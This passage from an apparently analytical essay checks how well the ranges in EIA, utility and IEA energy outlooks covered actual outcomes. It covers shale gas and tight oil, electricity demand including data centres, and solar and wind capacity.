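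In the entry on prices, EIA writes that the side cases affect prices mainly in the long term and stay close to the reference case until 2030, twenty years after the 2010 edition. This helps to explain why coverage was so low. Fuel prices are also among the quantities with the largest errors, which were too large for the small differences between the cases to cover. In the 2018 review, the reference case missed the price that power stations paid for natural gas by 36% on average, and crude oil prices by about 41%.

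A side case can widen the range without bringing it closer to the outcome, as happened with coal. Many high-growth cases projected more coal use than the reference case, because power plants in the model burned more coal to meet the extra demand for electricity. Actual coal use fell as cheap gas and environmental rules closed coal plants.

EIA attributes the overestimates of total energy use partly to the design of its cases. The standard side cases varied growth, oil prices, fuel supply and technology costs, but all assumed unchanged laws. Congress and federal agencies later reduced consumption through tax credits, appliance and fuel economy standards and other measures. The COVID-19 pandemic, a shift toward less energy-intensive industries and slower growth after the 2008 financial crisis reduced it further. High and low growth cases can represent some of these economic causes.

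### The 2026 outlook

In the 2026 edition, EIA renamed the reference case the Counterfactual Baseline and warned that it is not the most likely case, to try to stop people from reading it as a forecast. EIA's *case descriptions* compare it to the control in an experiment and say it assumes "evolutionary" technological growth. The new name is more accurate, but users no longer have a central estimate. They will probably rely more on the range of cases, although EIA did not design it for that purpose.

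The range for economic growth is narrow by past standards. The cases run from 1.2% to 2.2% a year through 2050, so the economy would reach the top of the range if it repeated its 2.2% growth rate from 2000 to 2025. EIA expects slower growth because the population and the labor force are growing more slowly. That is a reasonable argument for lowering the midpoint, but it doesn't justify a range that extends so little above it.

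After twenty-five years of compounding, the economy in 2050 is about 13% larger in the high case than in the baseline, and about 12% smaller in the low case. O'Neill and Desai found that GDP projections were off by more than 15% on average after only about ten years. Their long-horizon sample was small and included an unforeseen recession, but an error of that size would put the outcome outside the 2026 Outlook's range long before 2050.

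The 2026 edition covers other sources of past error less fully than earlier editions did. In its 2018 review, EIA named oil prices and economic activity as the two main contributors to the larger deviations, and it noted that recent editions had high and low cases for both. The 2026 edition has no high or low oil price case. Its three policy cases only remove federal rules, and no case adds stricter ones. Policy can loosen, as it did when Congress ended tax credits for clean vehicles early, but EIA found that over the longer record new laws and regulations had generally reduced energy intensity.

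The cases for total energy use run from a decline of 0.6% a year to growth of 0.2%, which would put use in 2050 between about 14% below the 2025 level and about 5% above it. Total use has stayed between 88 and 99 quads for about thirty years, so recent history supports a narrow range. But the outcome would fall far outside that range if energy use began to rise with the economy again, as it did before 1973. At 2.2% a year, consumption in 2050 would be 72% above the 2025 level. Even the High Electricity Demand case, which assumes exponential growth in AI servers, stays below the 5% increase at the top of the range.

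To model such futures, EIA is developing cases in which energy use and the economy grow at more similar rates and economic growth varies much more widely than before. It could not model them for the 2026 edition because NEMS can't adjust the growth rate in small steps and relies on the three growth scenarios that S&P supplies.

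## Shale gas and tight oil in the United States

American oil production had mostly declined since 1970 and gas production had barely grown for a decade, but both began to rise quickly in the late 2000s. Output of dry gas (natural gas with the heavier liquids removed) rose from 19.0 quads in 2006 to 38.8 in 2024, according to *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook* (Nystrom, 2025). Oil production more than doubled. EIA had been publishing side cases with faster drilling technology since before the boom, so its record shows how well such cases can cover a technical surprise.

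### Why shale became cheap to drill

Shale and other dense rocks hold a lot of gas and oil, but fluids move through them so slowly that an ordinary vertical well collects little. Geologists had long known about these resources. According to EIA's *Impact of Unconventional Gas Technology in the Annual Energy Outlook 2000*, shale, dense sandstone and coal seams already supplied 24% of the gas produced in America in 1998, though very little of that came from shale.

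Companies changed this by combining two older techniques. In horizontal drilling, the well turns sideways and runs for a kilometer or more inside the layer of rock, where a vertical well would only pass through it. In hydraulic fracturing, crews pump water and sand into the well at high pressure. The water cracks the rock and the sand holds the cracks open. A horizontal well fractured along its whole length drains far more rock than a vertical one, so each cubic foot of gas costs less to produce.

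By 2006, high gas prices and good results in the Barnett shale in Texas had encouraged companies to drill other shales. EIA reports that shale gas production then grew by 48% a year until 2010, almost a fivefold increase in four years. Companies soon used the same method to produce tight oil, which is oil from dense rock.

### The 2005 and 2010 editions against the outcome

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2005* had two cases with faster or slower progress in drilling technology and four with different oil prices. The 2010 edition had 38 side cases, according to EIA (2010), but only a few changed the gas supply. The table compares cases for the final year of each edition with actual production, rounded from EIA statistics. The 2010 projections come from Oil and Gas Investor, a trade magazine. One trillion cubic feet (Tcf) of gas contains about 1.04 quads.

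| | Lowest case | Reference case | Highest case | Actual 2015 | Actual 2020 | Actual 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 edition: gas in 2025, without Alaska (Tcf) | 17.4 | 19.6 | 22.5 | 27 | 34 | 37 |
| 2005 edition: crude oil in 2025 (million barrels a day) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 at most | 9.4 | 11.3 | 13.2 |
| 2010 edition: gas in 2035 (Tcf) | 17.4 | 23.3 | 25.9 | 27 | 34 | 37 |

The actual gas figures include Alaska, which adds only about 0.3 Tcf. The upper limit for oil comes from the case with the highest oil price, where total petroleum supply was 2.2 million barrels a day above the reference case. Synthetic fuel made from coal and gas accounted for 1.2 million of that, which leaves at most 1 million for crude.

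By 2015, gas production had already passed the highest figure for 2035. The 2005 edition's projections for 2015 were also too low. *EIA's Oil and Gas Outlook Through 2015* (Kendell, 2005) lists the expected changes by region, which add up to 1.9 Tcf more gas than in 2003 and 0.2 million barrels a day less oil. That gives about 21 Tcf and 5.5 million barrels a day in 2015. The gap between the faster technology case and the reference case grew each year and was only 2.9 Tcf by 2025, so the highest technology case for 2015 must have been below 24 Tcf. Actual production was 27 Tcf. For oil, adding even the full 1 million barrels a day from the highest-price case in 2025 gives 6.5 million, against an actual 9.4 million.

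In the 2010 edition, crude production stayed below 10 million barrels a day through 2035 in all the oil price and technology cases. Actual production passed that level in 2018. The boom therefore exceeded the published ranges in both editions, for oil as well as gas.

The supply cases in EIA's 2005 and 2010 editions didn't bound oil production, but those in some later editions generally did. In its 2026 retrospective, EIA didn't name the editions whose supply cases "generally bounded" production. It must have meant mainly later ones, which it prepared after tight oil had begun to show up in production data. EIA also remarked that even optimistic projections underestimated the growth, which fits the 2005 and 2010 editions well.

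According to EIA, gas production exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case in some years. Neither the 2005 nor the 2010 edition had a case with that name, so EIA was probably describing later editions here too. If so, it still set the top of the gas range too low after the boom had started. Nystrom found that successive editions regularly underestimated gas production, except briefly around 2015–2016, when oil prices had collapsed, and during the pandemic.

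### What the supply cases changed

In the 2005 edition, EIA modeled cases in which technology improved 50% faster or slower than its historical rate. Changing a small annual rate by half has only a modest effect, even after decades. For example, if better technology raises the yield of wells by 2% a year, the yield is 49% higher after twenty years. At 3% a year it is 81% higher, which is only 22% more than at 2%. EIA's results were of a similar size. In the faster case, projected 2025 production outside Alaska was 15% higher for gas and 7% higher for oil than in the reference case.

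The historical rate also reflected gradual improvement in older methods. EIA's model calculated whether each gas formation was worth drilling from local prices and costs, the quantity and quality of the gas, and accumulated technical progress. In the model, an unprofitable formation became profitable only when slow progress had cut its costs far enough. Horizontal drilling with fracturing made many such formations profitable within a few years. To represent that, EIA would have had to lower the starting cost of shale gas sharply, a much larger change than speeding up the old trend by half.

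EIA also kept oil prices at their reference level in both technology cases, so no case combined expensive oil with fast technical progress. The highest oil price in the 2005 edition was $48 a barrel in 2025, in 2003 dollars, but imported oil cost about $80 in the same dollars from 2011 to 2013. EIA had warned in 2005 that sustained high prices "may spur unforeseen technological innovation", but wrote that this effect was hard to quantify.

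The 2010 edition dealt with shale directly. EIA's *Importance of low-permeability natural gas reservoirs* describes three cases:

- no new shale gas wells from 2010;
- no new wells in shale or other dense rock;
- twice as many possible new wells in the undrilled part of each shale formation.

The third case raised the shale gas resource by 88%, from 347 to 652 Tcf, but raised total gas production in 2035 by only 11%. The added resource came from more wells, with the same recovery per well. The model also projected little demand for the extra gas. American consumption rose by 8%, and the country still imported 0.8 Tcf more than it exported. In reality, gas replaced much more coal than EIA expected, and companies built terminals to export it.

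These cases ranged from 25% below the reference case to 11% above it. EIA wrote that all three "are likely to be extremes", yet production in 2024 was about 60% above the reference figure for 2035. EIA's special cases focused more on shortage than on abundance. The only special gas supply case in the 2005 edition combined slower technological progress with no Alaska pipeline and no new import terminals beyond those already under construction, and two of the three special shale cases in 2010 assumed less gas.

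EIA has since begun to vary the recovery from each well, which the 2010 shale cases left fixed. In the 2012 edition, four shale resource cases gave gas prices in 2035 that differed by about $4 per million British thermal units, according to EIA's *Projected natural gas prices depend on shale gas resource economics*. In the 2026 edition, EIA changes recovery per well by 50% along with undiscovered resources and the pace of technical improvement. This improves on the 2005 design because a more productive well lowers the cost of gas from the first year.

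The current design still multiplies the yield of today's wells, so it can represent better or worse shale drilling but probably not a new way to extract oil or gas from other rock. A similar calculation in 2000 would have started with almost no shale production and raised it by only half. The low case is also proportionally further from the baseline than the high case, because it halves recovery per well while the high case raises it by half. An equally distant high case would double recovery.

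### Imports, prices, coal and emissions

Cheap gas affected many other quantities that EIA projected. The table compares reference-case projections for 2012 from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2006 with Projections to 2030* (2005) with actual values from EIA statistics. The oil figure is converted from the quads that EIA published.

| | Projected for 2012 | Actual 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Dry gas production (Tcf) | 19.1 | 24.0 |
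| Net gas imports (Tcf) | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| Coal production (quads) | 25.9 | 20.7 |
| Crude oil production (million barrels a day) | 5.9 | 6.5 |

Projected gas production was much too low and projected imports were much too high, but the two errors largely offset each other. Projected gas supply was 24.1 Tcf, only about 6% below the roughly 25.5 Tcf that Americans used. The oil projection was still only about 10% off, because tight oil grew later than shale gas.

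Kendell projected net U.S. gas imports of 7.0 Tcf in 2015, a quarter of consumption, with more than half arriving by ship as liquefied gas. Instead, the United States became a net exporter of gas in 2017. The 2005 edition projected net petroleum imports of 15.2 to 19.6 million barrels a day in 2025 across the reference, technology and highest-price cases, but the country had become a net exporter of petroleum by then.

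**Prices.** The technology cases in Kendell's presentation projected a 2015 wellhead gas price of $3.81 to $4.27 per thousand cubic feet, in 2003 dollars. The actual market price that year was about $2 in the same dollars. EIA had also expected prices to fall after 2004, but they were very high in 2008. Those high prices helped pay for the drilling that later pushed prices down. Nystrom's figure of an 83% fall between 2008 and 2024 starts from that peak, so it exaggerates the lasting change.

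The 2005 edition projected that rising gas prices would lead power companies to build many new coal plants after 2015. Coal-fired generation instead fell by 68% between 2006 and 2024. Power companies could switch to gas quickly because they already had the plants. Gruenspecht (2006), an EIA official, told the Senate that they had added over 230 gigawatts of capacity since 1999, nearly all of it gas-fired. Cheap gas made it worthwhile to run those plants more and coal plants less. Environmental rules and the growth of wind and solar power also contributed to coal's decline, especially in the 2020s.

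In the reference case of Conti (2010), from the EIA, US carbon dioxide emissions from energy grew by 0.3% a year without new policies. Actual emissions fell by about 15% between 2010 and 2024. The switch from coal to gas was a major cause, since burning gas releases roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of heat as burning coal. Renewable energy and slow growth in electricity demand also contributed.

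One surprise thus moved at least five quantities away from their projections. Several of them, including gas and coal production, were among the eighteen quantities used to calculate the 14% average coverage. EIA's overestimate of total energy use had other causes, though, because cheap gas should have increased energy use.

EIA's model got the direction of these effects right. In the 2005 edition's faster technology case, gas production rose, the price in 2025 fell by 9% and imports of liquefied gas fell by 11%. These changes were far too small because the case assumed too little technological improvement. A case with much cheaper drilling would have widened the ranges for production, prices and imports together, and probably the range for coal as well.

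Even so, electricity prices stayed close to the reference case because cheap gas and cheaper renewables offset rising equipment and regulatory costs, as EIA explains.

### Who expected the boom

The best candidates for having foreseen the shale boom are the companies that drilled the early wells. Mitchell Energy, a Texas gas producer, had worked on the Barnett shale since the early 1980s. Devon Energy bought Mitchell in 2002 and expanded horizontal drilling there. The companies based their decisions on how much gas their own wells produced and what each one cost. But an investment is weaker evidence of foresight than a published forecast, because it gives no figure for national production. Companies also invest in resources that fail, and those investments are easy to forget.

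Most published analysis did not anticipate a large increase in US gas production. *United States Natural Gas Prices to 2015*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, described the market in 2006 as flat to slightly declining, as it had been since the mid-1990s. EIA correctly expected gas from shale, dense sandstone and coal seams to become the largest source of US supply, but in its 2005 reference case their combined output grew by only 2 trillion cubic feet in 22 years.

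EIA recognized the change gradually, as production data came in. In May 2010, Gruenspecht (2010) told an industry workshop that the size of the shale resource was very uncertain. EIA's reference case that year projected that shale gas would grow from 6% of American gas consumption in 2008 to 24% in 2035. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) reported that shale gas had already reached 23% of American gas production in 2010 and projected that the country would become a net exporter of gas. By then EIA was extending a trend that drillers had seen in their own wells several years earlier.

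## Electricity demand forecasts, from overbuilding to data centres

Forecasts of American electricity demand were far too high in the 1970s, slightly too low around 1990, and too high again after 2005. Since 2022 utilities have raised their forecasts sharply to allow for the data centers that run internet services and AI models. It isn't clear yet whether the new forecasts are too high or too low.

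Utilities forecast annual electricity use, in terawatt-hours (TWh), and peak demand, the highest load at any one time, in gigawatts (GW). Peak demand determines how many power stations a utility needs. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

### Falling forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s

Electricity use grew by 8.5% a year in the 1950s and 7.4% in the 1960s, according to *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). Utilities planned for similar growth. Coal and nuclear plants take many years to approve and build, so a utility has to commit money long before it knows whether customers will need the power.

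From 1974 the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, published annual national projections of electricity demand. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory's brief *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* charts the ten-year growth rates that utilities reported to NERC. In 1977 they forecast growth of 5.7% a year. Their forecast fell to 4.0% in 1980, 2.8% in 1983 and 1.9% in 1989. Demand actually grew about 3% a year in the 1980s. At that rate, the 1977 forecast would have been about 30% too high after ten years.

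On a chart, these forecasts spread out like a fan because each new line rises less steeply than the last. Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck analyzed this "NERC fan" in 1985. In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (1989), Nelson, Peck and Uhler compared the projections with forecasts from simple, well-established models to find out whether forecasters should have done better. The pattern of revisions gives some reason to think so. If forecasters use all the available information, they should be about as likely to revise a forecast up as down, but between 1977 and 1989 the forecast growth rate fell eleven times and never rose.

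*NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical report on the 1974–1983 projections, suggests that utilities did not expect the economy to slow down, and that they either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would cut back in response. NREL adds that factories began generating more of their own power and that utilities paid customers to save electricity.

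Utilities that built for the forecast growth lost money on unneeded plants and became cautious. By the early 1990s most long-term forecasts were at 2% a year or less, and NREL found only small differences among them. Despite this agreement, the forecasts were too low. Demand was already exceeding them, and it grew by 2.4% a year in the 1990s. The error was much smaller than before, since a forecast of 2% annual growth is only 4% too low after ten years of 2.4% growth.

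Evaluators disagreed about whether NERC had begun to underestimate demand growth. *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004) argued that it consistently did. A reader replied in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* that NERC's projections assume average temperatures on peak days, while actual peaks depend on the weather. A hot summer can therefore make a good forecast of peak demand look too low.

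### Flat demand after 2005

Growth slowed again, to 0.8% a year in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, compared plans that twelve utilities in the western United States filed between 2003 and 2007 with what happened up to 2014.

Eleven of the twelve utilities overestimated electricity use. Summed over all years, each utility's forecasts were between 2% below and 19% above its actual load, with an average of about 8% above. On average, the utilities expected growth of 1.6% a year and got almost none. A forecast of no growth would have been more accurate for ten of them.

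Nine utilities also published low and high cases. The table gives the growth rates in percent a year.

| Utility | Low case | High case | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avista | 0.3 | 2.9 | −0.1 |
| Public Service Company of Colorado | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Idaho Power | 1.5 | 2.3 | −0.1 |
| NorthWestern | −1.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| PacifiCorp | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Portland General Electric | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
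| Puget Sound Energy | 1.2 | 2.3 | −0.2 |
| Seattle City Light | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Sierra Pacific | −0.2 | 2.5 | −0.9 |

Actual growth was within the forecast range for only two of the nine utilities (22%), NorthWestern and PacifiCorp. The study's text names Sierra Pacific instead of PacifiCorp, perhaps based on the whole path on a chart and not just growth to 2014. For the other seven utilities, growth was below the low case. The 2008 recession affected every utility, so the low coverage is weak evidence of overconfidence. The width of the ranges is better evidence. Colorado's cases differed by only 0.4 percentage points, and six of the nine low cases assumed growth of at least 0.3% a year, but electricity use then stagnated or fell.

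Utilities lowered their forecasts after 2008 but kept overestimating demand, mostly because they expected the economy to recover from the recession as quickly as it had from earlier ones. Many bought their economic forecasts from the same firm. One utility planner told Carvallo and colleagues that a vendor's county forecasts had consistently overstated the recovery, and that utilities might prefer outside forecasts because regulators trusted them more. Because many utilities shared a source, adding up their forecasts doesn't average out the errors.

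More complex models helped only a little. The three utilities with the most complex models had errors of 1% to 6%, but the three with the simplest models had smaller errors on average than the five in between.

The utilities bought more capacity than the growth in demand required. Between 2007 and 2014 they added over 8 GW of peak capacity, while their combined peak demand grew by less than 1 GW. Plant retirements explain about a third of the excess. New capacity generally followed the original plans even after demand fell below the low cases, so the forecast ranges apparently had little effect on what utilities built.

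The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a public planning body in the Pacific Northwest, lowered its whole range of electricity demand forecasts. Its new high forecast for 2030 was about the same as the low forecast in its previous plan (*Seventh Power Plan Regional Load Forecast to Be Lower*, 2015). Because the two ranges barely overlapped, actual demand was almost certain to fall outside at least one of them.

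### Rising forecasts since 2022

Wilson works at Grid Strategies, a consulting firm that adds up the forecasts utilities and grid operators file with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC still publishes ten-year projections, and its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* lists the last four. The table gives both sources' forecasts of growth in summer peak demand, though NERC's figures also cover Canada.

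| Year of forecast | Growth over five years, FERC filings (GW) | Growth over ten years, NERC (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 55 |
| 2023 | 38 | 80 |
| 2024 | 64 | 132 |
| 2025 | 166 | 224 |

Successive forecasts of electricity demand are now rising. Grid Strategies' 2025 five-year forecast, still the latest on its *Load Growth Forecast Reports* page in August 2026, projects that peak demand will grow by 3.7% a year and electricity use by 5.7% a year, raising use by 32% by 2030. Data centers account for about 90 GW of the projected 166 GW increase in peak demand, and industry and manufacturing for about 30 GW.

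The jump from 64 to 166 GW overstates how much expectations changed in one year. RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies' 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises* cites a forecast of 128 GW of growth to 2029 from Grid Strategies' previous report. The 64 GW covers only forecasts filed with FERC, so the 128 GW probably included updates that utilities issued after filing. The increase from 128 to 166 GW is about 30%.

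In 2026, PJM, the operator of a large grid in the eastern United States, lowered its forecast of peak demand for the years through 2032 (American Public Power Association, 2026). But the consulting firm ICF expects American electricity use to rise by 39% by 2035 (Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*).

Actual demand has grown much more slowly than the utilities' five-year forecast. EIA reports average growth of 2.1% a year over the last five years, which overstates the underlying trend because the period starts in 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand. EIA expects growth of 2% in both 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). If EIA is right, electricity use would have to grow by 8.3% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' figure, a rate the country last saw in the 1950s.

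Peak demand is also growing more slowly than forecast. An increase of 166 GW in five years would require an average of 33 GW a year. NERC's *Record Load Growth, High Temperatures Expected to Strain Grid This Summer* (2025) forecast a rise of 10 GW in 2025, already more than double the rise of the year before. Peak demand is growing faster in some regions. In Texas, weekly average peaks stayed above the 2023 record for six weeks from late July 2026, according to DiGangi's *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (2026).

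### EIA's High Electricity Demand case

The 2026 Annual Energy Outlook projects that electricity use will grow by 0.9% to 1.6% a year through 2050, slower in every case than the 2.1% a year of the last five years. If growth continued at 2.1%, use in 2050 would be 68% above the 2025 level, compared with 25% to 50% in EIA's cases.

The High Electricity Demand case is at the top of that range. Servers use 818 TWh in 2050, 84% more than in the baseline and over sixteen times their use in 2020. The case assumes that AI servers grow exponentially until 2050, that data centers need more electricity to support them, and that computing efficiency improves only at its historical rate.

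The case has two weaknesses as an upper bound. The baseline also assumes exponential growth in AI servers until at least 2040, so the two cases may have similar numbers of servers before then. And no case combines many more servers with faster economic growth, although each alone raises growth in total electricity demand to about 1.5% or 1.6% a year.

Other forecasters expect similar demand twenty years sooner. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* projects that American data centers will use 728 TWh in 2030. That figure covers whole data centers, while EIA's 818 TWh leaves out cooling and other equipment, but this difference is much too small to explain the twenty-year gap.

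Global projections have been steadier. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres worldwide used 415 TWh in 2024. Its base case reached 945 TWh in 2030, and its cases for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh. Steady growth toward the base case would have given about 476 TWh in 2025, and actual use was about 485 TWh, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). In November 2026 the IEA projected 1,000 TWh for 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The base case has needed little revision, but one year of data is a weak test of the 2035 range.

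### Reasons to think the forecasts are too high

A company that wants one data center may ask several utilities for a connection and build wherever it gets power first. Each utility can include some of the requested load in its forecast, so a national total can count the same project more than once. The Institute for Energy Research points to these repeated requests and to speculative proposals that developers may never build. It also notes that utilities use peak forecasts to justify investment, which gives them little reason to look for duplicates.

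Wilson and colleagues compared the roughly 90 GW of data centre growth that utilities expect by 2030 with two other estimates. A projection from chip shipments gave 65 GW, and a database of individual projects listed about 60 GW scheduled to start before 2029. They conclude that utilities overstate data centre growth by roughly 25 GW. Without that 25 GW, the forecast for total demand growth is still 141 GW, more than double the 64 GW filed in 2024.

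They also found a problem with the forecast of electricity use, which implies a load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) of 96% for new demand. Large data centers served by Dominion in Virginia had a load factor of 82%, and Duke Energy plans for 80%. Electric heating explains part of the gap, because it adds use in winter without raising the summer peak. If new demand had a load factor of 80% and the peak forecast were right, total use would rise by about 27% by 2030 instead of 32%.

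PJM lowered its forecast partly because it vetted requests from data centers and other large customers more carefully, which is direct evidence that closer checking lowers forecasts. The effect was small. Lower estimates for large loads reduced the forecast peak for summer 2026 by 0.7%, and a weaker economic outlook reduced it by another 0.5%.

Computers' electricity use has also been exaggerated before. In 1999 Mark Mills and Peter Huber wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of American electricity, and that computers and the internet would use half of it within about a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab redid the calculation using device counts and realistic power use and operating hours, and found that the estimate for the internet was about eight times too high. A later Berkeley Lab inventory put all office and network equipment at about 2% of American electricity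 use. Berkeley Lab's *What Can History Teach Us About Energy Forecasts* (2002) mentions another article by Koomey and others on how energy analysts and the mass media had spread inaccurate figures.

The predicted surge never came, and total electricity use barely grew after 2005. The 1999 forecast began with an overestimate of how much electricity computers were already using, whereas today's forecasts depend more on how many planned projects companies will finish. Koomey's rebuttal is therefore a reason to check the starting figures, but it is not strong evidence that future growth will be low.

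### Reasons to think they are too low

Recent forecasters who expected fast growth have repeatedly had to raise their numbers. In Latitude Media's *One US load growth estimate quadrupled in just two years*, Wilson remembers thinking that the 2023 forecast of 38 GW was "huge". *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the electricity industry's research institute EPRI, projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. Its range for data center demand is 60% higher than in EPRI's earlier scenarios.

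Duplicate requests can't explain every high forecast. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, bases its forecast on computer chips instead of connection requests. Its base case has US data center demand reaching about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033, according to *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (Walton, 2026). Data centers now draw between 20 and 40 GW on average, depending on the source, so 118 GW would mean growth of roughly 80 to 100 GW, close to the utilities' 90 GW. The chip-based projection of 65 GW, which made the utilities' forecast look 25 GW too high, dates from mid-2024, and newer chip-based work no longer supports that gap.

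Wilson and colleagues count sixteen data centers of at least about 1 GW, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW, that developers scheduled for 2026 and 2027. About half were under construction in late 2025. Nine percent of planned data centers include on-site generation, but those account for a third of the planned capacity. If they never draw on the grid, utility load figures will understate how much electricity data centers use.

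ICF found that PJM and the Texas grid have no spare capacity for demand growth after 2027. A shortage of power stations or grid connections could keep actual data-centre load below the forecasts, even if companies want all the electricity that BloombergNEF expects. An evaluator in 2030 would then have to decide whether to count a forecast of customer demand as wrong when the grid could not supply that demand.

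### Figures that would decide between them

The most useful missing figure is the metered load of existing data centers. S&P Global puts their use in 2025 at 366 TWh, about twice what EPRI's estimate of 4% to 5% implies. For 2026, one S&P Global (2026) page gives 4 GW for the Texas grid operator's region, and another S&P Global (2026) page gives 13.5 GW for the state. The region covers most of Texas, so the difference in area can't explain a threefold gap. The two figures probably count different facilities, and a forecaster who starts from the wrong one will have a large error before assuming any growth.

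Forecasters also need to know what share of requested load companies eventually use, and how soon. Wilson and Meyer (2025), in *Forecasting for Large Loads*, note that little historical data exists on large-load facilities. Utilities could collect it by giving each project one identifier across all its applications, then recording when the customer signs a contract, when the site opens, and how much power it draws each year afterwards. If customers used three quarters of the load in the current forecasts, data center growth would be about 68 GW, near the lower estimates.

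National totals will provide an answer sooner. If demand follows the utilities' forecasts, temperature-corrected peak demand in summer 2028 would be about 100 GW above 2025. If it grows by the 10 GW a year that NERC expected for 2025, it would be only 30 GW higher. Annual electricity use can be compared separately with EIA's range. The utilities' forecasts could prove too high and EIA's too low. If use grew steadily by 2% to 3% a year, it would be far below the utilities' 32% increase in 2030 but above all eleven of EIA's cases by 2050.

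## Solar and wind power in the International Energy Agency's outlooks

Solar power has exceeded official projections by so much that it is now the standard example of a failed energy outlook. Most of the criticism concerns the IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The IEA also underestimated wind power, but by far less, and the difference helps to explain what went wrong with the solar projections.

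### Which scenarios form a range

The IEA sorts its scenarios into two groups. For exploratory scenarios, it starts from government policies and calculates where they lead. For normative scenarios, it starts from a goal, usually a limit on global warming, and works out how the energy system would have to change to meet it.

The 2010 edition had three scenarios. Current Policies included only measures governments had already adopted. New Policies, the central scenario, also included plans governments had announced, interpreted cautiously. The 450 Scenario was normative. It described a path to keeping greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million, which would give about an even chance of limiting warming to 2°C.

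The IEA has since renamed New Policies as Stated Policies, and its main normative scenario is now Net Zero Emissions by 2050, which it added in 2021. For several years the IEA also published an Announced Pledges Scenario, in which governments meet all their climate goals on time. In the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), Current Policies and Stated Policies are the main exploratory scenarios.

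The exploratory scenarios are the natural range to compare with outcomes, because the IEA does not expect existing policies to lead to the normative ones. The comparison below also includes the normative scenario, which raises the top of the range for solar and wind.

### The 2010 outlook against the year 2020

The projections in the table come from the annex of the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2010*. The actual figures are rounded and come from the International Renewable Energy Agency, a separate body. Concentrating solar plants use mirrors to heat a fluid that drives a turbine.

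| Capacity in GW | 2008 | Current Policies, 2020 | New Policies, 2020 | 450 Scenario, 2020 | Actual 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 15 | 101 | 110 | 138 | 710 |
| Wind | 120 | 477 | 535 | 592 | 730 |
| Concentrating solar | 1 | 12 | 17 | 42 | 6.5 |

Actual solar capacity was 7.0 times the lowest projection (710 ÷ 101) and 5.1 times the highest (710 ÷ 138). Actual wind capacity was 1.5 times the lowest projection and 1.2 times the highest. Both count as misses in a coverage test, but a moderately wider range would have contained the outcome for wind and not for solar. Statistics on solar capacity differ by several percent, depending on whether they measure the output of the panels or the power that reaches the grid, but this hardly affects the result.

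By January 2015 the world had 180 GW of solar panels, an amount the 2010 edition had projected for 2024, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Capacity had therefore passed the highest projection for 2020 about six years early.

Old data contributed a little to the error. The edition's last historical year was 2008, and solar capacity grew quickly over the next two years. *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) puts capacity at 1,610 GW in 2023, 40 times the 2010 level, so the world had about 40 GW in 2010. The New Policies path is at roughly 27 GW in that year. Correcting the starting point would have added only about 13 GW to a projection that was 600 GW too low.

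The IEA overestimated some low-carbon technologies. Concentrating solar reached only about half of the lowest projection. In the 450 Scenario, concentrating solar plants generated almost as much electricity in 2020 as solar panels did, so the IEA partly misjudged which solar technology would succeed. Nuclear capacity stayed at around 400 GW, while all three scenarios had at least 476 GW in 2020.

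### Four retrospective studies

Metayer, Breyer and Fell reviewed the outlooks from 1994 to 2014 in a 2015 study for the Energy Watch Group and Lappeenranta University of Technology in Finland. They called the solar and wind projections "misleading", as pv magazine reported, and the Energy Watch Group accused the IEA of holding back the energy transition.

In *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (2017), Felix Creutzig and colleagues found that the IEA projected solar growth of 16% to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but actual growth averaged 38%. Solar capacity also grew by about 38% a year from 2008 to 2020, against 17% to 20% in the three scenarios of the IEA's 2010 outlook. Over a decade, growth of 19% a year multiplies capacity by 5.7, while growth of 38% multiplies it by 25.

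Sven Teske reviewed the IEA's outlooks from 2000 to 2020 for the University of Technology Sydney. He concluded that they had underestimated renewables and overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture. He saw a consistent bias toward futures that would disturb the fossil fuel industry least.

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer (2025), also at LUT, covered the editions from 1993 to 2022 and summarized their results in pv magazine. Here too, projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but those for solar and wind were far too low. In *Hits and Misses* (The Honest Broker, 2025), Roger Pielke Jr. examined their data and found that solar installations had far exceeded even the normative scenarios, while nuclear generation had been below all of them since 2010.

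Many of these researchers have a stake in the subject. Breyer's group designs energy systems that run entirely on renewables, Fell helped write Germany's renewable energy law, and Teske led energy scenarios for Greenpeace. Their numbers can easily be checked against the IEA's own tables, and they hold up, but the charge of bias is harder to establish.

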